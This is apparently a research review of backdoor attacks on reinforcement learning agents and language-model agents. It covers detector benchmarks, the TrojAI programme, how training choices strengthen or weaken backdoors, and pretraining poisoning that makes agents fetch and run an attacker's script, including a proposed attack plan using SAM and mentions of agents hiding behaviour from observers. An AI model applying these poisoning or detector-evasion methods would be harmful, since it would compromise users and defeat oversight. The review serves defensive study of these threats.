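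The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a defence gives a randomly chosen triggered step a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over three Atari games for patch triggers and over four competitive games for triggers in an opponent's moves.

| Detector | Patch, trained | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, trained | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
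|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

A "hard-coded" backdoor is a separate harmful policy that takes over when an exact trigger appears. STRIP is the best detector of ordinary patch backdoors but does no better than guessing on hard-coded ones, probably because its image blending destroys the exact match that activates them. PolicyGuard works about equally well on both.

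Guo and Huang also tested Q-Incept on Pong and Breakout, where PolicyGuard reached AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.864. On Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on 10% of clean ones. If the trigger appeared on 1 step in 100, PolicyGuard would correctly flag about 75 steps in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000. A defence that replaced every flagged action would therefore mostly interfere with normal play. Guo and Huang didn't measure how much of the agent's return such interventions would save.

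Unlike BehaviorGuard's designers, they tested an adaptive attack. The attacker chose harmful actions that the detector classified as normal, then tried to train the agent to take them. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the poisoning rate exceeded 40%, and by then its ordinary play had suffered and the detector's uncertainty had risen. This is encouraging, but it covers one strategy in two competitive games.

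### Why these results don't give a ranking

The defences differ in what they require, the attacks used to test them and what their designers measured. The table includes the neuron detector that Vyas and colleagues tested in 2024. MARNet is an attack on teams of cooperating agents.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Attacks in the main tests | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Policy, value network, clean environment | TrojDRL, BackdooRL, MARNet | Score after retraining |
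| SHINE | Policy, recordings of failures | TrojDRL, BackdooRL, MARNet | Score after retraining |
| PolicyCleanse | Environment, ability to retrain | BackdooRL and variants | Share of searches that find a trigger |
| Neuron detector | Neuron activity, clean episodes | Triggers that look normal | Episodes correctly flagged |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean runs | TrojDRL, BackdooRL, MARNet | Score during play |
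| Plan2Cleanse | Simulator | BackdooRL, SleeperNets | Searches that find a trigger, score during play |
| PolicyGuard | Observations, actions, clean episodes | TrojDRL, BackdooRL, hard-coded versions | AUROC for single steps |

A high AUROC can't be converted into a return, because the return also depends on what the defender does after an alarm and how much harm each missed step causes. Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same game. A clean agent scores 445 on Breakout in *BehaviorGuard* and 22.9 in *Plan2Cleanse*, which stops the game early.

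Chen and colleagues found that input projection cut the clean Breakout score by 52%. In *Plan2Cleanse*, it cut the score by only 6%, from 22.9 to 21.5, and gave the best results under attack on both Pong and Breakout. The shorter games in *Plan2Cleanse* may explain part of the difference, since a small loss of skill has less time to accumulate. The number of directions kept in the projection could explain more of it. *Plan2Cleanse* also reports identical means and standard deviations with and without the trigger for both projection and BIRD, so its table may list a single set of results twice for each defence.

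## TrojAI: a government programme's tests of backdoor detectors

Most designers of defences for agents have chosen their own test attacks. TrojAI, a US government programme, instead gave competing teams the same sets of models and scored their detectors on other models that the teams never saw. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, where they use "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

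The programme focused on a buyer who receives a finished model and can't inspect its training data. In most rounds, a detector had to estimate the probability that such a model was poisoned.

### How a round worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several partner laboratories. For each round, the evaluators trained clean and poisoned models in roughly equal numbers and divided them into three sets. The teams built their detectors on the training set and submitted them as software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden test set on its own machines, without internet access. Because teams could submit about twice a day, the evaluators used a third set, the holdout, to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

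The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a detector gives to the right answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. One that is 90% sure scores 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so a few confident mistakes can greatly worsen a good average score. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later switched to AUROC, the measure used for PolicyGuard, but calculated it over whole models instead of single steps.

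Hiding the test models seems to have kept teams from learning the test set by trial and error. When the evaluators re-examined submissions to a 2021 image round, they found that detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout.

### Triggers that belong to the environment

TrojDRL's grey square never appears in a normal game of Breakout, so an attacker has to alter the picture before it reaches the policy. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed triggers that don't require this. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern inside Ω, the set of observations that the unaltered environment can produce, while a "simple" trigger lies outside Ω. In Breakout, an in-distribution trigger could be the ball reaching a particular place at a particular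 speed and angle.

They demonstrated the idea in a lava grid much like the one Vyas and colleagues later used to test their neuron detector. The trigger was a cross or T of lava squares. Once the agent had seen it, the agent earned a reward only for stepping into the pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 with it. In a second experiment, they retrained one of four agents that had learned to surround a moving target together. The trigger was the team being one step away from completing the circle, and the retrained agent learned to stop at that point.

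Such triggers are probably hard to remove from observations. Input projection may leave a lava cross in place, just as it left the missing tile in Breakout, because either pattern can appear in clean observations. A filter that erased the cross would also hide real lava from the agent.

These triggers are also harder to search for. BIRD searches for one fixed pattern to add to every observation, whereas a lava cross can appear anywhere in the agent's view. The defender would have to search through situations that the environment can produce, and might mistake a triggered failure for poor training.

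In-distribution triggers also have a drawback for the attacker, because they sometimes occur naturally. The agent may then misbehave with no attacker present, so the attacker needs a pattern that is possible but very rare. The proofs behind BadRL and SleeperNets assume that the trigger never occurs naturally.

Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised that these triggers are hard to detect, but they tested no defences. Three years later, Vyas and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied the triggers since.

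### The four reinforcement learning rounds

TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds used 1,912 agents, about a tenth of all the models in the programme. The evaluators trained the agents in the first three rounds with PPO and those in the fourth with OPAC², their own actor-critic algorithm. Ashcraft and several colleagues published the four environments in a separate paper in 2025.

| Round | Agents (training / test / holdout) | Trigger | Poisoned behaviour |
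|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 / 238 / 238 | Rescaled observation | Walks into lava |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 / 296 / 296 | Five lava squares in a cross | Walks into the cross |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 / 48 / 48 | Pattern of wall colours | Goes to the wrong object |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 / 80 / 80 | Other objects flank or follow the robot | Drives at the obstacle |

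In LavaWorld, the agent sees a 7×7 block of squares in front of it and has to find the one gap in a line of lava. The trigger multiplies every number in the observation by one constant and adds another. The normal environment can't produce the resulting observation, so LavaWorld is the only one of the four rounds without an in-distribution trigger. Randomized LavaWorld scatters the lava at random, so its trigger, a cross, can occur by chance.

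Colorful Memory requires a policy with a memory, because the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The walls have random colours, and a particular pattern makes the agent choose the other object. The patterns that Reese and colleagues list cover nine squares and use five colour codes. If the colours are independent and equally likely, a given pattern has a chance of 1 in 5⁹, or about 1 in 2 million, of appearing in an episode, so an owner could test the agent for a very long time without seeing it.

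The Safety Gymnasium agent is a simulated wheeled robot that senses distances in every direction. It must reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects move around. These objects normally don't interact with the robot, but they activate the backdoor when they keep a fixed position beside or behind it. This is probably the most realistic of the four triggers, because an attacker would only need to control a few nearby vehicles.

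The evaluators planted all these backdoors by changing the rewards in a share of the training episodes. In a triggered LavaWorld episode, entering lava earns a reward and reaching the goal earns nothing. (The report's formula contradicts this description by giving no reward for lava.) The agent therefore loses no later reward by entering lava, which avoids the problem that defeated TrojDRL's fixed bonus. But this attacker controls the reward for the whole episode, which is more power than most attackers in the research papers have.

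### What the best detectors examined

The research institute SRI reached an AUROC of 1.00 in both lava rounds. For many ordinary observations, its detector calculates how much a small change in each part of the observation would alter the agent's preferred action and its estimate of the state's value. A second network, trained on agents known to be clean or poisoned, then uses these results to classify the agent. In one example with no trigger present, lava in front of a clean agent made it less inclined to move forward, but had no such effect on a poisoned agent.

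This detector also reached 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without any adjustment for the new environment. Transfer matters here because the evaluators released the training agents for that round in stages. Teams at first had only one example, as Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*.

Other detectors never ran the agent. One, from the International Computer Science Institute, classified agents by simple statistics of their weights, such as averages, extremes and eigenvalues. It scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld. A linear classifier that used the weights themselves scored 1.00 and 0.89. The lower scores on Randomized LavaWorld could be due to the in-distribution trigger, but the agents in that round were also much larger. On Safety Gymnasium, the best score was 0.999, from a team at Indiana University whose general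 method also relies on weight statistics.

None of these methods looks for the trigger, so it didn't matter that an in-distribution trigger is hard to find. Reese and colleagues call trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition and list SRI's lava results under that heading, but they also say that SRI's detector does not explicitly search for a trigger. In the reinforcement learning rounds, the evidence favours comparing a suspect agent with known clean and poisoned ones.

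Agents that performed better at their ordinary task were harder to classify. On Colorful Memory, 17 detectors were right about 95% of the time for agents with lower average rewards and 85% for those with higher ones, but the lower-reward group contains only eight agents. The published margins of error understate the uncertainty because they treat the 816 classifications as independent, although these cover just 48 agents. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one agent, which had its own colour pattern.

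### Comparison with images and language

The table gives a leading score for some of the programme's rounds.

| Round | Test models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
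| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 0.98 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Poisoned agents appear easier to detect than poisoned image classifiers. This may be partly because the teams had three more years of practice by 2023. Size may also matter, since Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models, where there is less room to conceal a backdoor. The files for a LavaWorld agent average only about 0.3 megabytes. But those for a Randomized LavaWorld agent average about 69, not far below the 103 for a classifier from the first image round, so size can't be the whole explanation.

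The near-perfect scores on the agents may also partly reflect easy backdoors, as the language rounds suggest. In April 2024, the evaluators trained language models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed text. The models had memorised these phrases so thoroughly that they would complete one from its first word, which gave the backdoor away. The evaluators then switched to triggers that changed the meaning of an answer, for example by making the model answer correctly and then advertise an invented product. On the instruction-following models that October, every submitted detector scored below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The evaluators never made a comparable improvement to the agents' backdoors.

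### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI held separate rounds for removing backdoors from image classifiers and language models, but none for reinforcement learning agents. The score, called fidelity, multiplies two fractions:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. For a clean model, the first factor is 1.

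On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94 in one part of the report and 0.97 in another. The method corrects the network's internal activity as each image comes in and needs a set of reference images. On language models, the best fidelity on a December 2024 leaderboard was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average.

Even 0.52 is only about 0.09 higher than the score for returning every model unchanged. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 language models were poisoned and nine were clean. Returning them all unchanged would score 0 on each poisoned model and 1 on each clean one, for an average of 0.43.

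### What the tests left out

TrojAI solved two problems that affect the research papers on agents. It tested every team's detector on the same hidden models, and someone other than the detector's designer calculated the score. NIST also publishes training sets, so later researchers can use the same agents.

Those training sets are also a weakness. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the LavaWorld set contains a known percentage of agents poisoned with a known trigger. A company that has downloaded one suspicious agent is unlikely to have a hundred poisoned agents trained on the same task. The share of poisoned agents among those it downloads would also be very different. If 1 in 1,000 downloaded agents were poisoned, and a detector caught 95% of poisoned agents but raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones, about 50 of every 51 alarms would be false.

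The reinforcement learning rounds also didn't compare ways of poisoning an agent. Reese and colleagues knew of newer attacks that need less poison or are better hidden, but used only the basic method from their earlier rounds. The scores therefore don't show whether the same detectors would catch an agent poisoned by SleeperNets or Q-Incept, or one whose weights an attacker had edited directly. The rounds also didn't test defences that act while the agent is running.

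The evaluators also finalised the poisoned agents before the detectors ran, so no attacker could adapt to a detector. They came closest to an adaptive test in a round on Android malware, where they first tried existing detectors to make the round difficult. The best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest attack. Programme researchers also built GRASP, a method of planting backdoors that evades gradient-based trigger search. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also disguise a model's weights, but nobody tried this in the reinforcement learning rounds.

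The evaluators also did some exploratory work that never became a round. They built simple environments that rewarded agents for hiding bad behaviour from an observer until it was safe to act, and tested whether agents would learn to do this on their own. No agent did, although the evaluators could easily plant such behaviour by poisoning. They also experimented briefly with backdoors in teams of agents. They expect these backdoors to be harder to detect because the agents could divide the harmful behaviour between them.

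### The programme's own lessons

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is feasible, but that detection methods rarely transfer from one kind of model to another without much extra work. They consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still contain part of it. They also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave like backdoors, as when a classifier learns to associate cows with grass. A detector that flags such a model has found a real fault, but this doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

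Their main practical advice is to defend every stage of the supply chain by checking where data and models come from, testing models independently before use, filtering inputs and monitoring behaviour after deployment. This advice suits reinforcement learning, where the attacker may be the supplier of a dataset, simulator or training library. But TrojAI's evidence on agents covers only one stage, the inspection of a finished policy.

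## A study of 14,664 cases: how ordinary training choices change a backdoor

TrojAI's evaluators tested many detectors but planted their agents' backdoors with one basic method. In *Angel or Demon*, presented at ICML in 2026, Ma and colleagues tested no detectors but ran four attacks on agents trained with and without seven common additions to the training code. This appears to be the largest systematic study of how training methods affect backdoors in agents. One addition, SAM, made backdoors much stronger on some tasks. The other six usually weakened the backdoor, the agent's ordinary performance, or both.

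### Why agents lose the ability to learn

After long training, a neural network often learns new material less well than a fresh network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by training an old network and a fresh one on the same new data and comparing their errors:

loss of plasticity = error of the old network − error of the fresh network

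If the old network ends with an error of 0.3 and the fresh one with 0.1, the loss of plasticity is 0.2.

Agents are prone to plasticity loss because their training data and their estimates of future reward keep changing as the policy improves. Networks that have lost plasticity tend to have large weights and many neurons that barely respond, but Klein and colleagues found that researchers had rarely established which of these traits cause the loss. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PPO agents lose plasticity too.

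Ma and colleagues tested seven remedies, which they call interventions:

- Shrink & Perturb shrinks every weight slightly and adds a small random amount.
- Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any input.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to keep their average and spread steady.
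- ReDo periodically resets the neurons that respond least.
- SAM, short for sharpness-aware minimisation, favours weights that would still work well after a small change.

### What the 14,664 cases are

The experiments used nine simulated tasks. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two had more complicated physics (landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs), and three involved robots. The agents learned with PPO. The attacks were TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, and all used a poisoning rate of at most 0.4%. Ma and colleagues designed 47 backdoors for these tasks, 20 of which had more than one trigger. Every trigger was a false sensor reading, such as a wrong angle for a robot's body.

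They used two threat models, in which the attacker either poisons the agent while its owner is training it from scratch or retrains a finished agent. With the seven interventions and a baseline without any, this gives

2 threat models × 8 training settings × 47 backdoors × 4 attacks × 3 seeds = 9,024 cases

Five combinations of interventions add another 5,640. The total therefore represents 4,888 different experiments, each run three times.

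The agents were small, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and the study did not include Atari games or Q-Incept. The attacks also differed from their original versions. All four could overwrite the agent's actions, BadRL ran without its computed triggers, and SleeperNets used the same reward settings on every task.

Ma and colleagues measured attack success rate and benign return, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the target performance for the task scores 100%. They didn't report a clean agent's attack success rate on these nine tasks. That baseline could be near 50% for pole balancing, which has only two actions. But some of the backdoors clearly did harm. On the landing task, an agent scored 244 without the trigger and −883 with it, far below the −175 of a random policy.

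### Which interventions helped

When the attacker poisoned the original training, most interventions made little difference. Layer normalisation had the largest effect on attack success, lowering it on the robots from 59.5% to 45.5%. It also cut benign return by over 30% on two tasks with rare rewards. SAM left attack success almost unchanged.

The effects were larger when the attacker retrained a finished agent. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates, and the last gives benign return on the robots.

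| Intervention | Classic control | Physics | Robots | Benign return, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 23.4% | 17.8% | 74.5% |
| Shrink & Perturb | 72.6% | 19.5% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| Weight clipping | 60.4% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 54.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 63.1% | 24.3% | 15.7% | 56.5% |
| Layer normalisation | 72.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% | 56.8% |
| ReDo | 73.6% | 21.3% | 15.2% | 60.5% |
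| SAM | 68.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 81.4% |

The table leaves out weight decay because some of its published results look wrong. For agents poisoned from scratch on the physics tasks, three of the four attacks have identical figures with and without weight decay, including the standard deviations, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

Ma and colleagues report that weight clipping reduced attack success by 17.46%, which is a relative change. Averaged over the nine tasks, weight clipping lowered the success rate from about 44% to 36%, while SAM raised it from about 44% to 48%.

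They also use "mitigation" for cases where the backdoor worked more often. In a separate test on the physics tasks, TrojDRL succeeded 24% to 31% of the time with weight clipping and 18% without it. They still conclude that clipping "stably mitigates" the attack, apparently because benign return fell to between 83% and 91%. That drop might lead an owner to reject the agent, but an owner who deployed it anyway would be at greater risk from the backdoor.

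It is also unclear how much of the lost performance is due to the poison. Ma and colleagues blame the poison because no single intervention lowered a clean agent's score by more than 1.2 points. But that comparison seems to cover only training from scratch. To isolate the poison's effect, they would also have to retrain finished agents with each intervention and no poison.

### Where SAM made backdoors stronger

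On the robots, SAM raised both attack success and benign return, the attacker's two goals. But almost three quarters of the gain in attack success came from TrojDRL, which went from 34.4% to 77.8%. UNIDOOR rose from 26.4% to 38.4% and BadRL from 0.5% to 5.8%, while SleeperNets fell from 9.9% to 8.2%. On the classic tasks, all four attacks did slightly worse with SAM. These results are good evidence that SAM strengthens TrojDRL on these robots, but not that it strengthens backdoors in general.

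The same is true of the combinations. Three of the five included SAM, and on the robots the best of these reached a success rate of 41.8% with a benign return of 91.5%. On the physics tasks, the same three reached success rates of only 20.7% to 23.7%, lower than SAM alone.

### The proposed mechanism

Much of the backdoor in a poisoned agent seems to depend on a few unusually large weights. Ma and colleagues found them by comparing one layer of a poisoned network with the same layer of a clean one. Weight clipping shrinks these weights and some that the agent needs for its ordinary task, so the agent has to relearn both the backdoor and the task at once. A finished agent has larger weights than one trained from scratch, which would explain why clipping affects it more.

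Ma and colleagues explain the effect of spectral normalisation in terms of gradients, the directions in which individual training examples push the weights. They compared the gradients of 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. Without an intervention, the triggered state's gradient was almost at right angles to the others, so learning the backdoor barely interfered with ordinary play. With spectral normalisation, the gradients were almost parallel, so the backdoor and the ordinary task relied on the same weights and both became harder to learn reliably. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single example.

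For SAM, the explanation depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the network's error rises when its weights change slightly. Backdoor attacks widened the range of sharpness during training by 635%, compared with 99% for the size of the weights. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, then calculates the update from there. This gives sharp directions more influence. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, SAM multiplies a poisoned example's effect in the backdoor direction by

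1 + ρλ‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

Here ρ is the length of the trial move, λ is the sharpness in the backdoor direction, g is the gradient of the whole batch, and r is the part of g perpendicular to the backdoor direction. If ρ = 0.01, λ = 50, ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.8, the factor is 1 + 0.01 × 50 × 0.64 = 1.32, so the poisoned example counts for about a third more. If g points entirely in the backdoor direction, r is 0 and SAM adds nothing.

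The proof assumes that every poisoned example pushes in the same direction. That is unlikely for the 20 backdoors with several triggers, some of which call for opposite actions. The proof also covers only one update, so it is weak evidence about the finished agent, and it doesn't explain why SAM weakened all four attacks on the classic tasks.

Research on image classifiers offers some independent support. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on poisoned images with SAM made the neurons most sensitive to the trigger respond to it even more strongly. Its proposed defence uses this effect by training a classifier with SAM so that the poisoned images stand out and are easier to remove from the dataset. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*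 (2023) had already used SAM to weaken backdoors by retraining finished classifiers on clean images. SAM can therefore help either the attacker or the defender, depending on who uses it and on what data.

### An attack plan and an untested detector

Ma and colleagues use these mechanisms to propose a general plan for poisoning finished agents. The attacker first frees some of the network's capacity, then makes the backdoor share more of its weights with the ordinary task, and finally stabilises both. The evidence for this plan comes from the three combinations with SAM, so it too is limited to the robots.

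The study also proposes a way to predict which combinations of interventions are dangerous. It ranks each intervention by its effect on weight size, sharpness and the variety of directions a layer uses, then adds up the differences between the interventions in a combination. Combinations with larger totals had higher attack success rates, but the study shows this for only three combinations, two of which had nearly identical rates (41.7% and 41.8%).

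The researchers suggest that defenders monitor sharpness during training and look for sudden changes. They haven't built or tested such a detector, and acknowledge that choosing a threshold would be hard. Sharpness ranged from about −2 to 3 for one backdoor and from about −26,000 to 36,000 for another. An attacker might also evade the monitor by using SAM, which reduced the sharpness caused by backdoors to about 2% of its previous level. Someone who downloads a finished agent can't monitor its training.

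### The training recipe as a test condition

A result on plain PPO may not hold for an agent trained with one of these interventions. An intervention can even change which attack succeeds more often. When the attacker retrained finished agents on the classic tasks, TrojDRL succeeded 74.9% of the time and SleeperNets 72.4%. Weight clipping reduced TrojDRL's success rate to 58.5%, but SleeperNets' only to 71.5%. For agents poisoned from scratch on the robots, layer normalisation reduced SleeperNets from 49.3% to 10.7%, but TrojDRL only from 97.4% to 87.9%.

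The effect of an intervention also depends on the learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on two multi-agent tasks, with agents trained using DDPG and MADDPG. When the attacker poisoned the original training, layer normalisation cut the attack's success rate from 50–67% to 1–21%. It had almost no effect on attacks against finished DDPG agents, whereas with PPO, the interventions had mattered more for finished agents.

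The best training recipe depends on the task, so researchers can't solve this by testing one modern recipe. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with layer or spectral normalisation, but note that layer normalisation helps greatly on a simulated dog and does harm on a set of robot-arm tasks. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that periodically resetting the network worked better alone than with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise they tried. Plain PPO is still a reasonable baseline. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as the state of the art among methods that learn only from the current policy's experience.

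### Defences or side effects?

Some interventions weaken backdoors, but this looks more like a side effect than a defence, because an attacker who retrains a finished agent also controls the training code. Ma and colleagues note that this attacker can drop weight clipping and ReDo with little effect on the agent's performance. Normalisation is harder to remove because the network has learned to depend on it, so it could give an owner more lasting protection. But on the robots, layer normalisation only lowered attack success from 17.8% to 12.5%, and the attacker could still add SAM.

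An attacker who poisons the owner's training may have to accept the owner's settings, but can adapt the trigger, the false rewards or the poisoning rate to them. Ma and colleagues tested one such change by restoring BadRL's computed triggers, and report that this made it less sensitive to the interventions. Their main example is weight clipping on the physics tasks, where they say that BadRL's success rate without computed triggers fell from 27.7% to 20.2%. However, the 20.2% matches their earlier result for Shrink & Perturb. Their earlier figure for weight clipping is 29.2%, which would mean that weight clipping did not lower the success rate even without computed triggers.

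UNIDOOR comes closest to an adaptive attack, because it adjusts its false rewards as the agent learns. When it poisoned the robots' original training, layer normalisation lowered its success rate only from 88.8% to 82.3%.

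## Language-model agents: backdoors that survive reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). If software runs the commands the model writes, the model becomes an agent that can change files and contact other machines. In 2026, several teams planted backdoors that make such agents run an attacker's command, and clean reinforcement learning mostly failed to remove them.

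### How reinforcement learning shapes a language model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, with rewards based on human preferences or on tasks a program can check.

With preferences, people compare two answers, A and B, to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns a score r for each answer so that

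probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 73%. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. A common shortcut called DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

With checkable tasks, the model might have to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and calculates

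advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The group average replaces the critic that TrojDRL's agents used.

Poison can enter at each stage. Anyone who publishes web pages may get poisoned text into the pretraining data, and anyone who supplies preference comparisons can falsify them. The author of a task environment controls both what the agent observes and how the checker scores it, which is more control than Daze assumes its malicious simulator developer has. Developers also often start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of someone else's model, which may already be poisoned. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that people often treat datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes.

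### Poisoned preferences

An attacker can poison preference data by adding a trigger to some requests and marking the worse answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to give bad answers high scores when the trigger is present, and the language model learns to write them. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr used this approach to plant a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request. They found it much harder to plant than earlier language-model backdoors.

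*PoisonBench*, also from 2024, is a benchmark for this kind of poisoning. It covers attacks that insert a chosen name into answers and attacks that make answers less helpful or truthful when a trigger is present. In tests on over 20 models, all now old, larger models were not reliably more resistant, and attacks did more damage when a larger share of the data was poisoned. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones. *PoisonBench* scores written answers, so it doesn't show whether poisoned preferences can make an agent run a harmful command.

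### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, followed a backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to fine-tune each model on command-line tasks and general questions, apply DPO with about 9,400 preference pairs, and run GRPO on 200 checkable tasks.

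The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one memorised command gives them lasting control. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking type of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

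They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which the assistant obeys the trigger, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. The prose worked far better, reaching 92.7% with the file-path trigger and the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a belief less easily than a habit of responding. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would also miss the prose.

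The 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the malicious command. The table gives both this rate and the rate for single answers, which is closer to the attack success rate in the studies of game-playing agents. All figures are for the prose documents after the final stage, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
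|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-answer measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but extra attempts help less than one might expect. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per answer of setting off the rare-string backdoor, 32 answers would produce at least one success on about 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on certain requests.

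Average success rose with model size for both triggers. However, individual runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so three runs per size give only a rough idea of the trend. Hu and colleagues expect leading models, which are far larger than 4 billion parameters, to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

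After the clean training, the poisoned agents never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of answers when Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from its test requests. They did not run a matching test for the file path. The file-path requests asked the agent to set something up, and the researchers had excluded such requests from the rare-string test because the requests alone might activate the backdoor. Some of the 92.7% may therefore come from the type of request and not from the path. A test with the same requests and unrelated paths would show whether it does.

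Ordinary performance gave no warning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### Why neither a share nor a count is enough

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents at every model size, which suggests measuring an attacker's budget as a number of documents. But with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues' backdoor failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 answers to 1.4% of requests. The 0.1% poisoning rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents.

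The number of documents needed therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Writing gibberish after a phrase is simpler than producing an exact command in a new format after several stages of clean training. Results at low budgets are also erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and the models trained on different amounts of text.

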